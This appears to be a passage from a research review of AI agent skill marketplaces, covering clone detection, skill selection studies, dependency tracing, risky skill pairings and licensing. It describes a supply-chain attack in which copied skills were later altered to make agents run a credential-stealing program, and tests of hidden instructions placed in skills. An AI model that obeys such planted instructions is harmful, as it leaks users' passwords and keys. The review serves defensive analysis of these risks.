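For six files, *A* is 2.45 and *B* is 1.49, so on average 3.75 files are unbeaten and 2.25 are superseded. That is 38%. The share also rises with the size of the family:

| Unrelated files in the family | Superseded if the measures are independent | Superseded if they move together |
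| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13% | 50% |
| 6 | 38% | 83% |
| 26 | 68% | 96% |

The real measures are probably somewhere in between, because longer files usually but not always have more code blocks. The reported 67% is well within the range chance could produce. The rise from 41% to 67% may not mean much either, since a sample seven times as large would normally include larger families.

The study has better evidence that some skills are redundant. In its earlier version, Zhu and colleagues found 483 skills, about 8% of those in families, for which more than 70% of the key lines appeared word for word in a longer skill of the same family. A user who switched to the longer version would lose fairly little, though it could lack up to 30% of the shorter skill's key lines. Showing that one version is better would require running the same tasks with both, as Tessl did in its benchmark.

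The researchers conclude from the 41% figure that someone browsing the marketplace has a 41% chance of finding an inferior version. They propose that a marketplace group the members of a family, show one first and link to the alternatives, rather than delete copies. This proposal doesn't depend on that figure, and it would be useful even if the marketplace chose which member to show first by another measure, such as performance on test tasks.

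### Where the copies come from

For the earlier sample, the study divides prolific accounts into three groups. Originators write skills that others copy. For example, davila7 had 663 skills, 49% of which also appeared under other accounts. Independent creators, such as GPTomics, had no detected clones. Aggregators collect other people's skills. The most extreme was clawdbot, with 283 skills, 99% of which also appeared elsewhere. One of its repositories held 236 skills, 234 of them identical to skills in a repository owned by openclaw.

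Zhu and colleagues describe this as wholesale mirroring that a marketplace's users can't see. But Clawdbot was OpenClaw's name until January 2026, so the account probably belonged to the same project and was left over from the name change. The researchers treat the two accounts as different authors, so each of the 234 matches would count as a clone pair across authors, even though the same people may have been behind both.

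A leftover repository still inflates the catalogue. Removing exact duplicates reduced the earlier sample from 20,000 skills to 18,056, and this repository could account for 234 of the 1,944 removed, or 12%. A marketplace could easily fix this by comparing whole repositories, finding that two are 99% identical and listing only one, without judging individual skills.

The openclaw account had 3,423 skills in the sample, close to the 3,498 on ClawHub as a whole on 5 February. The account may therefore have been storing the registry's skills, which many different people had written. If so, the study overstates how concentrated authorship is, because it counted those people as one author.

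It is also hard to tell which version came first. The study orders the members of a family by each repository's creation date on GitHub. By that method, the 7,068-character PDF skill dates from April 2025, six months before Anthropic introduced the format, so the repository must have existed before anyone added the skill to it. Anthropic published its own PDF skill when it launched the format, which may be the real source of many of the copies. The most copied name among the families the study describes was `skill-creator`, with 62 copies from 52 authors, and Anthropic also published a skill by that name at the launch.

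### Finding the copies of a flagged skill

Clone detection can be useful even if nobody knows who copied whom. When a reviewer finds a dangerous instruction in one skill, as during ClawHavoc, a marketplace can use the detector to list similar skills and check those next. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, since comparing 20,000 skills in the study took under 30 seconds on one processor.

To measure the benefit, Zhu and colleagues searched the earlier sample for six kinds of risky code, such as passwords written directly into a file or commands for attacking websites. They found 141 skills with such code, 127 of which had at least one clone. They counted 1,100 clones from 119 authors, and 777 of the clones were under a different account from the original.

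Only 316 of the 1,100 clones, or 29%, still had the risky code. A marketplace that automatically removed every clone of a flagged skill would take down more harmless copies than risky ones. It would be better to give reviewers a list of the clones to check. Many of the 141 starting skills were also probably legitimate security-testing tools. One of davila7's skills, for testing websites, had 30 clones in 22 other accounts, and nine of them kept the attack code.

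The count of 316 clones is slightly puzzling, because the researchers say they searched the whole sample for the risky code, and that search should have found the clones directly. They may have started from only some of the skills it found, or counted some clones more than once. Either way, a plain text search is enough to find copies of known code. Clone detection should help more when someone has reworded a malicious instruction, because there is no fixed text to search for.

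### Copies that change after they are listed

A copy can also be harmless when it is listed and become dangerous later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by researchers at a company that sells security for AI agents, describes an attack of this kind on skills.sh in the summer of 2026. The attacker copied all the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, to a GitHub account with a name very similar to the original's.

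The copied skills were identical to the originals when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. Six days later the attacker changed them so that agents would run a program that stole passwords and access keys. People had already been installing them, and on the day of the change they ranked eighth on the site's trending list. Because the files stayed on GitHub, the listings kept their rank and install counts while the contents changed. Lentzsch and colleagues had used an Alexa trip planner to expose the same weakness in Amazon's store.

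By 2 August the family's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs warns that this isn't the number of victims, which nobody knows. On 11 July the site showed 46,600 installs across six skills, and the most popular one had 7,800, almost exactly a sixth of the total. People were evidently installing all six together, and the site counted each such installation six times. If that pattern held, 1.7 million installs would mean fewer than 300,000 installations of the set, and one person could have made several of them.

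The attacker also published two related packages on PyPI. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. By contrast, the altered skills stayed up for about three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem. Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, according to TechRadar.

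Clone detection could have raised an early warning on 5 July by showing that a different account had published a set of skills identical to a well-known project's. Exact duplicates are too common for that alone to justify removal, but the look-alike account name should have made these copies stand out. The later change would have been harder to detect because the attacker put the harmful command in a separate set-up document, which agents would read when following the skills' instructions, and SkillClone compares only SKILL.md files. A marketplace would also need to hash every file in a skill's folder and check again whenever one changed.

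A further problem is that malicious copies are themselves copied. In November 2026 the security company AIR Security described another attacker, who had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills since July. The attacker's original account was gone, but 487 public repositories still contained the malware on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). GitHub records 413 of these as forks, which makes them easy to trace. The other 74 had no such link to the original and had to be found by comparing their contents.

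## Spring 2026: agents as users and publishers of skills

Even harmless copies of a skill can cause problems once somebody installs them. The agent usually chooses which skill to use, and the description of every installed copy takes up space in its context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. By contrast, a phone owner with five note-taking apps chooses which one to open, and the other four don't get in the way.

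The model has to reprocess the whole list of skill descriptions at each step of a task. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave agents 1,000 skills they didn't need, and the average input per run rose from 485,000 tokens to 1.95 million.

An agent normally sees only the skills on its own machine, so most marketplace listings never reach it. Duplicates affect its choices when a user installs several of them or when the agent searches a marketplace itself.

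### Skill shadowing

In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) of the software company Databricks measured how an agent's performance changes as its skill library grows. They took their tasks from *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which each task comes with skills meant to help and a program that checks the result. They kept 38 combinations of task and model in which every supplied skill raised the pass rate by at least four percentage points, 21 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents attempted the tasks with only the helpful skills, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills.

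With 202 skills, the pass rate was 21 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 15 to 27). The study's tables imply that it fell from about 47% to 27%, a relative drop of more than 40%. The abstract gives the drop as "21%", which makes it sound smaller than it was.

To find the cause, Song and Wei sorted the runs into three groups: those in which the agent opened only helpful skills, those in which it opened at least one other skill, and those in which it opened none. A larger library can change the share of runs in each group, and it can also change how often the runs within a group succeed. The researchers call the loss from the first change skill shadowing and the loss from the second context overhead. Each is a sum over the three groups:

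```text
shadowing = sum of (share before − share after) × pass rate after
context   = sum of share before × (pass rate before − pass rate after)
```

For example, the share of runs that used only helpful skills fell from 88.0% to 52.6%, and the pass rate within that group fell from 52% to 45%. This group contributes (0.880 − 0.526) × 0.45 = 0.16 to shadowing and 0.880 × (0.52 − 0.45) = 0.06 to context overhead. With the other two groups included, the study's totals, in percentage points, are:

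| Skills in library | Shadowing | Context overhead | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 102 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 202 | 14 | 7 | 21 |

Shadowing increased as the library grew, while the estimate for context overhead barely changed. Song and Wei conclude that selection is the main problem. However, the confidence interval for context overhead at 202 skills runs from −13 to 25 points, so its true effect could be zero, or larger than the effect of shadowing.

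The two models also failed in different ways. Haiku mostly stopped using skills, and the share of its runs with no skill rose from 19% to 66%. Sonnet kept using them but opened at least one wrong skill in 14% of runs. For Sonnet alone, the estimated context overhead (11 points) was larger than the shadowing (4 points), but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The main result therefore depends heavily on Haiku, the smaller model.

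The name "shadowing" suggests that a wrong skill hides the right one. This happened in a task about counting coins in a Mario video, where agents opened a general skill for extracting video frames instead of the three supplied skills. It is unclear how often agents made such mistakes. One table lists 109 runs with the largest library in which the agent first picked a wrong skill, but another implies that agents opened a wrong skill in only about 44 of the 494 runs. By the second count, agents opened no skill more than four times as often as they opened a wrong one.

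### Why agents stop opening skills

Liu and colleagues found the same failure in a larger test. They kept the helpful skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks and added skills from a marketplace. With 1,000 added, three open-weight models opened 27.4% of the skills they needed, down from 73.6%. In about half the runs, they opened none.

The models could still recognise most of the right skills, picking 73.9% of those needed when they only had to choose from the same list. They evidently had trouble choosing skills while also reading files and planning the work.

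Task success fell less steeply, from 51.6% to 38.6%, because a capable model can often complete a task without the skill. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on 37 tasks fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, even though the share of needed skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. A user who looked only at the finished work might not notice that the agent was using fewer skills.

The researchers also replaced the names, locations and descriptions of the unneeded skills with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised the share of needed skills the agents opened from 18.6% to 63.9%. At least for those tasks, the length of the list therefore explains little of the problem, and the content of the other descriptions mattered much more.

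The problem can start with far fewer than 1,000 skills. In *Skill-Use* (2026), the main drop came between one installed skill and ten. Most failures were again runs in which the agent used no skill. Agents rarely picked the wrong skill, and when they did, it was mainly because of broad, overlapping descriptions.

The most direct test of how similar descriptions affect skill selection is Li (2026), *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. Li had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini pick one invented skill for each task, with no option to pick none. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always picked the right one. When the library instead held ten skills and a similar-sounding competitor for each, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points.

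Li's competing skills did different jobs, though. One skill added numbers and its competitor averaged them, so the wrong choice gave a wrong answer. An agent choosing between two identical copies of `invoice-check` gets the same result from either.

### The missing test of real duplicates

None of these experiments recreates a marketplace in which most skills have a clone. Song and Wei removed identical files from their library but kept skills that shared a name and had different text. Liu and colleagues made sure no added skill duplicated a needed one. *SkillCoach* (2026) tests selection with 35,554 real SKILL.md files, but only after deduplication. Removing copies makes an experiment easier to score because each task then has a clear right answer.

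Real duplicates could do less harm than these results suggest, because several copies might do the job equally well, or more harm if they crowd out other skills. *Skill++* (2026) provides some evidence of crowding out in a system that selects a limited number of skills for each task. Confusion between similar skills and crowding out by generic or duplicate skills together caused 70% of the system's errors.

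The researchers reduced these errors by rewriting each new skill's description to distinguish it from similar ones already in the library. This nearly eliminated cases in which a similar skill replaced the right one, and halved crowding. A public skill's author would find this hard to do, since they don't know what else each user has installed, but an installer could rewrite the descriptions on the user's machine.

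A better experiment would add real clones from a marketplace and count any working copy as a correct choice. It could then measure whether the agent finishes the task, since that matters more to the user than which copy the agent opened.

### Curated skills and skills written by models

The first version of *SkillsBench*, from February 2026, tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 84 tasks. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a reported gain of 16.2 percentage points, so the agents passed about two-thirds more often. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, and skills lowered the pass rate on 16 tasks.

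The current version covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations, including newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. This doesn't show that the value of skills stayed constant as models improved, because the tasks changed too. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that even some tasks that appear in two versions of the benchmark have different instructions, skills or environments.

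The benchmark also tests skills under favourable conditions. Its organisers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on the organisers' 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. A randomly chosen marketplace skill would presumably help much less.

Longer skills didn't produce larger gains. Tasks with skills of standard length gained 21.5 points, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. The second group had only five tasks, but the result is another reason to doubt the clone study's method, which treats length as a sign that a version is better.

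*SkillsBench* also tested whether models could write their own skills. In the first version, agents wrote down relevant procedures before starting, and their pass rate averaged 1.3 points lower than without skills. In the current version, one session writes skills using Anthropic's skill-creator and a fresh session attempts the task with them. The results were worse:

| Agent and model | No skills | Model-written skills | Curated skills |
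| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues examined a small selection of runs to find out why. In some skills, the model had presented mistakes as fact. In one, it wrote that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The organisers later changed the test to accept that interpretation, so it is less clear that this was a mistake. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up time the agent needed for the task.

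In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs examined, the agent never mentioned the model-written skills. Those runs therefore can't show how good the skills are. They also don't explain the drop of more than 11 points, because a skill the agent never opens should have little effect on the result.

The models had no expert to consult and no chance to revise a skill after seeing it fail. Results can be better when models get feedback. *Selm* (2026) describes a library that an AI system kept revising as it worked on spreadsheet tasks. Growing the library from five skills to ten made no difference. After the system also removed skills that repeatedly got negative feedback, it achieved 36.43% accuracy with the final library, compared with 30.0% without skills.

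### Hierarchies and shortlists

One remedy is to arrange skills in a hierarchy, so that an agent first chooses a category such as "data processing" and then looks only at the skills in it. Li reports that this helped in the tests with invented skills. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, built a larger version called AgentSkillOS:

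1. A model divides the skills into categories and subcategories until each group is small.
2. For each task, the model follows the relevant branches and collects every skill that might help.
3. It removes duplicates and irrelevant skills, leaving at most eight.
4. It plans which skill should handle each part of the task and in what order.

The researchers tested AgentSkillOS on 30 tasks, such as making slides and videos, with pools of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 skills. They used another model to compare the results in pairs, without a reference answer. AgentSkillOS ranked above ordinary Claude Code at every pool size. For the largest pool, however, its hierarchy contained only the 10,000 most installed skills, and a separate search covered the rest.

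It isn't clear how much the hierarchy contributed. Even when given exactly the right skills, Claude Code did worse than AgentSkillOS, so much of the advantage came from the planning in the fourth step. AgentSkillOS also used Claude Opus 4.5 for planning, while Claude Code had only Sonnet 4.5. The experiment didn't compare the hierarchy with a simpler search for relevant skills.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* tests such simpler methods. With 1,000 unneeded skills, having a model choose up to five skills before the work began raised GLM-5's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5% and reduced average token use across the three models by 72%. With 10,000, the full list was too long for a model to choose from directly. Searching for candidates first and having a model choose among them worked best, with a success rate of 50.4% across the three models.

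With 1,000 skills, making a shortlist typically adds 19 seconds with the first method and 41 with the second. It can also leave out a skill that the agent needs halfway through a task. Both drawbacks seem acceptable for a long task but less so for a quick question.

### How EvoMap pays agents to publish

Agents can publish instructions as well as use them. On EvoMap, they share solutions with each other through a central catalogue called the Hub. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, collected about 1.59 million items from 128,054 agents, covering 11 February to 30 March 2026.

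EvoMap uses its own format instead of SKILL.md. A Gene describes how to approach a type of task and how to check the result, while a Capsule contains a solution for a specific case. A credit system rewards agents for sharing them:

1. A new agent receives 200 credits, which it can spend on publishing or fetching items.
2. Faced with a task, it searches its own store and then the Hub. If nothing fits, it creates a solution, which it can publish if sharing is switched on.
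3. The Hub rejects items that are too similar to existing ones and scores the rest. An item that scores at least 25 becomes visible to other agents, and its publisher earns 20 credits.
4. Each time another agent fetches the item, the publisher earns between 0 and 12 more credits, depending on its score.
5. Agents can also earn credits by reporting test results or by winning bounties for particular tasks.

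About three-quarters of visible Capsules score too low to earn more than two credits per fetch. The publisher of such a Capsule would need ten fetches to earn as much as it got when the Capsule became visible. An agent can therefore earn more by publishing many Capsules than by improving one.

### Little reuse and few checks

About 75% of items became visible, but agents never fetched 98% of all items. The few they fetched were nearly always usable, so the main problem was that agents didn't choose the rest. Removing near-copies at submission evidently wasn't enough to make the catalogue useful. Many items were probably too specialised, since 59% didn't fit into any group of similar items.

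Ye and colleagues blame the credits for the mass production of unused items. Some users described publishing items just to collect credits, but the study had no comparison group without credits, and skills.sh grew very quickly without paying anyone. Some unused items may also have had little chance to be used, because 73% of EvoMap's items were less than 30 days old when the researchers collected them, and users complained that the Hub was often unavailable.

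EvoMap's score is supposed to help good items replace worse ones:

score = 0.35 × intrinsic quality + 0.30 × use + 0.20 × votes + 0.15 × freshness

Because 98% of items were unused and 99% had no votes, the score depended mostly on its intrinsic quality component, which is the average of six measures. The publisher reports five of these without proof, including its own confidence and the number of lines it changed.

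To test the score, the researchers published items made from paraphrased abstracts of academic papers. With typical values for the self-reported measures, the items scored higher than 65% of visible Capsules. With the best possible values, they beat 75%. Exaggerating the measures added only 1.6 points to the score, so the larger problem is that text with no working solution could outrank most of the catalogue.

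EvoMap was also meant to record how each solution changed. The researchers collected only 95 such records, alongside 792,481 Capsules, either because agents rarely published them or because the data collection missed them. So few records provide little evidence that solutions improved between versions.

The checks on whether solutions worked were weak too. About two-thirds of Genes (66.0%) had no test, and another 18.2% had one that always passed, such as a command that only prints "ok". The other 15.8% had tests that failed when the researchers ran them without the solution, as a real test should. A broken test would also fail, so the share of Genes with useful tests could be lower.

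Ye and colleagues suggest that EvoMap run the tests itself and check the claimed changes against the actual files. This would catch many false claims, but agents would still earn credits for valid solutions nobody needs. Paying only for reuse would remove the incentive to publish these. However, someone with many agents could then earn credits by having them fetch one another's items, unless each fetch cost more than it paid.

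## June 2026: reuse without version, licence or dependency records

EvoMap provides a way to record how one solution grew out of another, even if its agents rarely used it, but the SKILL.md format does not. On 6 June 2026, Jia and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, which then listed 1,640,440 skills, and downloaded 1,434,046 of them from GitHub. They wanted to know what each skill needs to work and how much of that its author had recorded in machine-readable form.

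More than a third of the skills depended on another skill, a software package or an outside service, but hardly any had a field that declared the dependency.

### Finding dependencies in ordinary prose

Suppose the SKILL.md for `invoice-check` had three more lines with instructions to install a package for reading PDFs, convert foreign amounts with a skill called `currency-rates`, and look up orders through the company's MCP server. Conventional tools for listing a program's components look for packages, mainly in manifests and lockfiles, so they might find the PDF package but would miss the skill and the server.

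Jia and colleagues built an analyser that looks for all three kinds:

1. It separates the front matter from the body and collects possible dependencies from fields, commands and sentences.
2. It checks the context of each one. An installation command is strong evidence. A package that the text only mentions counts if a package registry has that exact name and the surrounding words suggest the skill needs it. The analyser notes doubtful cases but leaves them out of the results.
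3. It sorts the rest into skills, packages and services.
4. It looks up each skill and package it has found and searches for their dependencies in turn. A list of skills already visited stops it from going round in circles when two skills refer to each other.

To test the analyser, two researchers independently marked the dependencies in 500 skills. They disagreed on 11 records and settled on a final list of 1,586. The analyser found 98% of these, and 92% of what it reported was correct, which gives an F1 score of 0.95. A general-purpose language model scored 0.52 on the same task, and the best conventional tool scored 0.58 on packages alone. The analyser also scored 0.95 in a second test on 100 skills with longer chains of dependencies.

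The analyser may be less accurate on the whole catalogue. The researchers chose 500 skills with many dependencies, about three per skill, whereas most skills on SkillsMP have none. A typical skill therefore gives the analyser more chances to report a dependency that doesn't exist. The tests also seem to have scored each link by the name of its target. If a skill mentioned `code-review` and the analyser linked it to the wrong one of many skills with that name, the score might not have shown the error.

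### What authors write down

| Information | Share of the 1,434,046 skills |
| --- | --- |
| Description in the front matter | 99.52% |
| Name in the front matter | 99.49% |
| Version in the front matter | 20.12% |
| Licence in the front matter | 11.25% |
| A field that could declare dependencies | 1.40% |
| At least one dependency found by the analyser | 36.60% |

About 20,000 skills (1.40%) have a dependency field, while 524,802 have a dependency. Even if every skill with the field had a dependency, the field would cover less than 4% of the skills that need it.

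Outside services were the most common kind of dependency (22.25% of skills), followed by packages (15.48%) and other skills (8.92%). Some skills had more than one kind.

Most authors fill in only the fields that agents use, but careful authors can record much more in the same format. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 research skills, all of which have a version number. The library's front matter names an author for 159 skills and a licence for 159. The four skills with no licence listed there fall under the repository's licence. Many other repositories also have a separate licence file, so Jia and colleagues' figure of 11.25%, which counts only licences in the front matter, underestimates how many skills have a licence.

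ClawHub adds its own fields to the basic skill format. According to OpenClaw's *Skill format*, authors can use them to list the programs, packages and passwords a skill needs, and the registry's security analysis flags any skill whose code uses an undeclared password. The fields have no entry for dependencies on other skills, and other marketplaces and agents can ignore them.

### One name, many files

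Nearly every skill has a name, but the name doesn't uniquely identify it. On SkillsMP, 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other, compared with 46.3% on skills.sh in February. Descriptions aren't unique either, since 25.88% of skills shared theirs. In 11.57% of skills, the name in the front matter didn't match the folder name, which breaks one of the specification's few rules.

Most shared names (88.76%) appeared in more than one repository, and 99.31% belonged to files with different contents. Jia and colleagues compared hashes, which can't distinguish a lightly edited copy from an unrelated skill, so their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that these are mostly different skills that happen to share a name. In Zhu and colleagues' earlier sample, most same-named clones were edited copies.

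If `invoice-check` includes an instruction to use `currency-rates` and twelve files have that name, an installer can't tell which one the author meant, whether or not the twelve share an origin. One may have current exchange rates and another a table from last year. npm avoids this by allowing only one package per name.

### A web-design skill with 1,754 packages

The skill `windows-95-web-designer` names three other skills and no packages as dependencies. When the analyser traced the dependencies of those three skills, and then the dependencies of each component it found, it reached 1,938 components, of which 1,754 were packages and 184 were skills and services.

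Jia and colleagues inspected this skill and others like it by hand. These skills typically coordinate a longer job. The author names a few other skills to do the actual work, but may never have checked what those skills themselves require.

A skill for making websites look like Windows 95 has a dependency count of 1,754 packages. The count includes optional dependencies and the packages that other packages need, and an agent opens a skill only when it decides to use it. The count is therefore closer to everything the agent could end up installing than to what it would install for one task. This skill is also an extreme case. The median skill had 0.5 indirect dependencies for each direct one, although the ratio was above 130 for the top 1% of skills.

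Smaller cases are common, though. The npm package `rimraf` deletes folders, so a cautious user might want to know if a skill uses it. The analyser found 1,495 skills that depend on it directly and 5,160 more that depend on it only through another skill. Overall, 71.87% of the links between skills and npm packages were indirect in this way, as were 73.33% of those for PyPI packages.

Some skills also depend on each other in a circle. About 30% of skills with dependencies led to at least one such loop. The largest in the study contains 140 skills on storing bitcoin securely, all of which refer to one another. Jia and colleagues recommend treating such groups as single units, because a change to one member could affect the rest. But if two skills truly required each other, neither author could have finished first. Many of these links are probably closer to "see also" references than to real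 requirements, and the same may be true of some links behind the 1,938 components.

### Why reading one file isn't a review

At the launch, Anthropic advised users to read all the files in a skill from a less trusted source. Someone who did that with `windows-95-web-designer` would find the names of three skills but no packages. They would then have to find the right three skills, read them, and do the same for everything those skills mention.

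The Agent Skills specification says scripts should be self-contained or "clearly document dependencies", but a script can also download files it needs when it runs, and a reviewer can't read those files beforehand. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the full set of dependencies therefore doesn't have to exist when the agent finds or opens a skill.

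Jia and colleagues measured how often a warning sign appeared only in a skill's dependencies. In 6,097 cases, a skill or one of its dependencies contained instructions for the agent to download code from the web and run it. In 3,888 of those (64%), the instructions were only in a dependency. A reviewer would therefore have to check dependencies as well as the skill itself. The counts come from matching text patterns, and most matches may be harmless, so they don't measure how many skills are dangerous.

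Known malware was much rarer. The researchers searched for skills that Koi, Snyk and Antiy had reported and found 194 affected skills, 26 of them only through a dependency. (The study's text says 13.40% of skills inherit such a problem, but that figure is a share of these 194 skills, not of the 1.43 million.) Copies of `clawhub1`, a malicious skill first reported on ClawHub, were still in another person's GitHub repository, where other skills could load them. The researchers notified the repository's owner.

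The figures for `axios`, a popular npm package that attackers once compromised, should be read with similar care. The analyser linked 3,413 skills to it, 68 directly and the rest indirectly. An infected version could have reached these skills only while it was available. But many of the installation commands didn't specify a version, so the agent would have installed whichever version npm offered that day. A lockfile would show which users got the infected version.

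### When harmless skills are combined

Two skills can each pass a review and still create a risk together. `invoice-check` can read the company's files but can't send them anywhere, while a skill for posting to a chat service can send data out but doesn't read files. An agent with both installed can read the company's files and send them out through the chat service.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure how often two skills are risky together but not alone. They searched 1,520 skills from ClawHub for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files, using passwords and sending data over the network, and defined ten risky combinations of these abilities. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 contained a risky combination on their own. The other 651 can form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%) had a risky combination. Most of these pairs combined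 reading files with sending data over the network.

That figure is a count of text matches, and a web address in the documentation was enough to mark a skill as able to use the network. The researchers therefore sampled 200 matches, 20 for each risky combination. Two language models assessed the matches, then a person made the final decision and judged 39 to be real risks. After adjusting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of all matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

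One pair can match several combinations, so the 18.2% doesn't convert directly into a share of pairs. The researchers' best guess is that about 4% of the 211,575 pairs carry a real risk. That figure depends on a single reviewer, who saw the models' answers before deciding and accepted all 159 verdicts on which the two models agreed. The study also pairs every skill with every other and doesn't cover which ones people install together.

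Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on such a combination. They gave three Claude models pairs of skills that together could download, save and run a file, and openly asked them to download a script and run it. Each model had nine trials. Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps every time. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the ninth. Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

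The skills mattered less than the model. In a further test, the researchers gave six models from other companies the same request and changed only the installed skills. The models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. This isn't very surprising, because an agent with a command line can already read files and download programs without any skills.

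Most attackers, though, would more likely hide an instruction in one skill or in a file the agent reads than ask openly. The researchers tried hidden instructions in 44 trials, and none led the models to take the forbidden action. These were small tests of a few attacks, so better attacks might still work.

The study proposes a check that runs at installation, takes less than a millisecond and warns about new combinations. But if only about one warning in five is real, users would soon learn to click past them. Limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data would protect against the same leak without guessing what each skill does.

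### Copying a skill that has no licence

GitHub's *Licensing a repository* says that ordinary copyright law applies to a public repository without a licence, so nobody else may reproduce, distribute or adapt the work. GitHub's guide to choosing a licence adds that anyone who publishes in a public GitHub repository agrees to let other users view and fork it, and that exceptions in copyright law may permit some copying.

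Someone who finds an unlicensed `invoice-check` skill on GitHub can fork it there, but they need the author's permission or a legal exception to copy the folder into a new repository, edit it and upload it to ClawHub.

On ClawHub, the copy would then appear to be free for anyone to use. OpenClaw puts every skill in the registry under MIT-0, a licence that allows any use, including commercial use, without crediting the author. Uploaders can't choose different terms. This works well for people who upload their own skills, but uploaders can't give away rights they don't have, and a user who relies on the MIT-0 label can't easily find out whether the real author agreed to it. Even a skill under the ordinary MIT licence causes a problem, because that licence requires copies to keep the author's copyright notice and MIT-0 doesn't.

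ClawHub's one partial safeguard is that its web importer accepts skills only from public repositories that the user owns and that aren't forks. This prevents someone from importing a stranger's repository with a few clicks, but the rules for uploading from one's own computer are looser. The restriction also means that an honest user who adapted a skill in a fork has to upload it another way, which loses GitHub's record of the original.

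Some skills come with a licence that forbids copying. *Licensing AI Agent Skills* (Duan, 2026), a post to a mailing list on open-source licences, cites the terms of Anthropic's skill for Word documents, which prohibit extracting, adapting or distributing it. If Anthropic's PDF skill has the same terms, some of the many copies of PDF skills in the clone study may breach them.

Duan also asks whether anyone can own a skill, since the US Copyright Office has said that prompts alone don't give a person enough control to qualify for copyright. That statement is about who owns what a model produces from a prompt, not who owns the prompt itself. Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* makes this distinction and says that prompts and specifications written by people may be copyrightable. Fontana (2026), who works at Red Hat, replied to Duan that he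 thinks skills generally need explicit licences.

If someone described a task in one sentence and Claude wrote the whole skill, there may be little human authorship for copyright to protect. But a stranger can't tell from a SKILL.md file whether a person or a model wrote it, so it is safer to assume that someone owns the text.

Licences can be tracked on a large scale. Sha and colleagues built 114,565 skills from journal articles, code repositories and web pages, and recorded each source's licence where they could identify one. Most had an explicit open licence. The main exception was web pages, which they had checked for plagiarism but describe as "not legally cleared". The skills they collected ready-made from other people lacked such records.

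### What a copy loses

People who copy a skill by hand usually don't keep a record of its source, and Jia and colleagues cite a complaint about this from Claude Code users. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026), a paper on clone detection, notes that registries don't track the link between a copy and its source either.

First, the author can lose credit, because a copier can delete their name. Users can then lose one of the few reasons to trust a stranger's skill, which is that its author is well known.

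Missing source records also make it harder for fixes to reach users. If the author of `invoice-check` discovers that it treats credit notes as bills and corrects the mistake, someone who installed it with a tool that recorded the source can update. But someone who copied the folder last month, or installed it from a third party's repository, still has the mistake and no reason to suspect it.

Warnings about unsafe skills fail for the same reason. If a researcher finds that `invoice-check` leaks bank details, the warning will give that skill's name and repository. Someone who has a copy named `supplier-bill-audit` from a different account won't know that the warning applies to it.

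ClawHub records the origin of each skill it installs in a hidden file, `origin.json`, inside the skill's folder, so the record survives if someone copies the whole folder. It probably doesn't survive republication on ClawHub, because the registry's upload rules exclude hidden paths.

One advantage of losing the connection to the original is that later tampering doesn't affect saved copies. The attacker who altered the Paperclip skills in July couldn't change copies that people had already saved. A company can therefore review a skill once and keep its own copy, as long as somebody checks the original for fixes from time to time.

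### How often authors update their skills

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced 84,200 skills on GitHub through 750,898 commits (recorded changes to a repository). After their creation, 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times, and 4% changed more than 20 times. Most of the frequently changed skills came with scripts, documents or other files tied to a particular project, so their authors had to revise them as the project changed.

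These figures make upkeep look better than it is. The researchers started with 296,051 candidate skills, from repositories with more than three stars and some recent activity, and kept only skills with more than three commits. Every skill in the sample should therefore have had at least about three later changes, and "fewer than five" mostly means three or four. If none of the excluded candidates had five or more changes, the 41.5% of sampled skills that did make up about 12% of all candidates. The true share may be a little higher because the candidates included duplicates, but the researchers had also left out the least visible repositories, where upkeep is probably worse.

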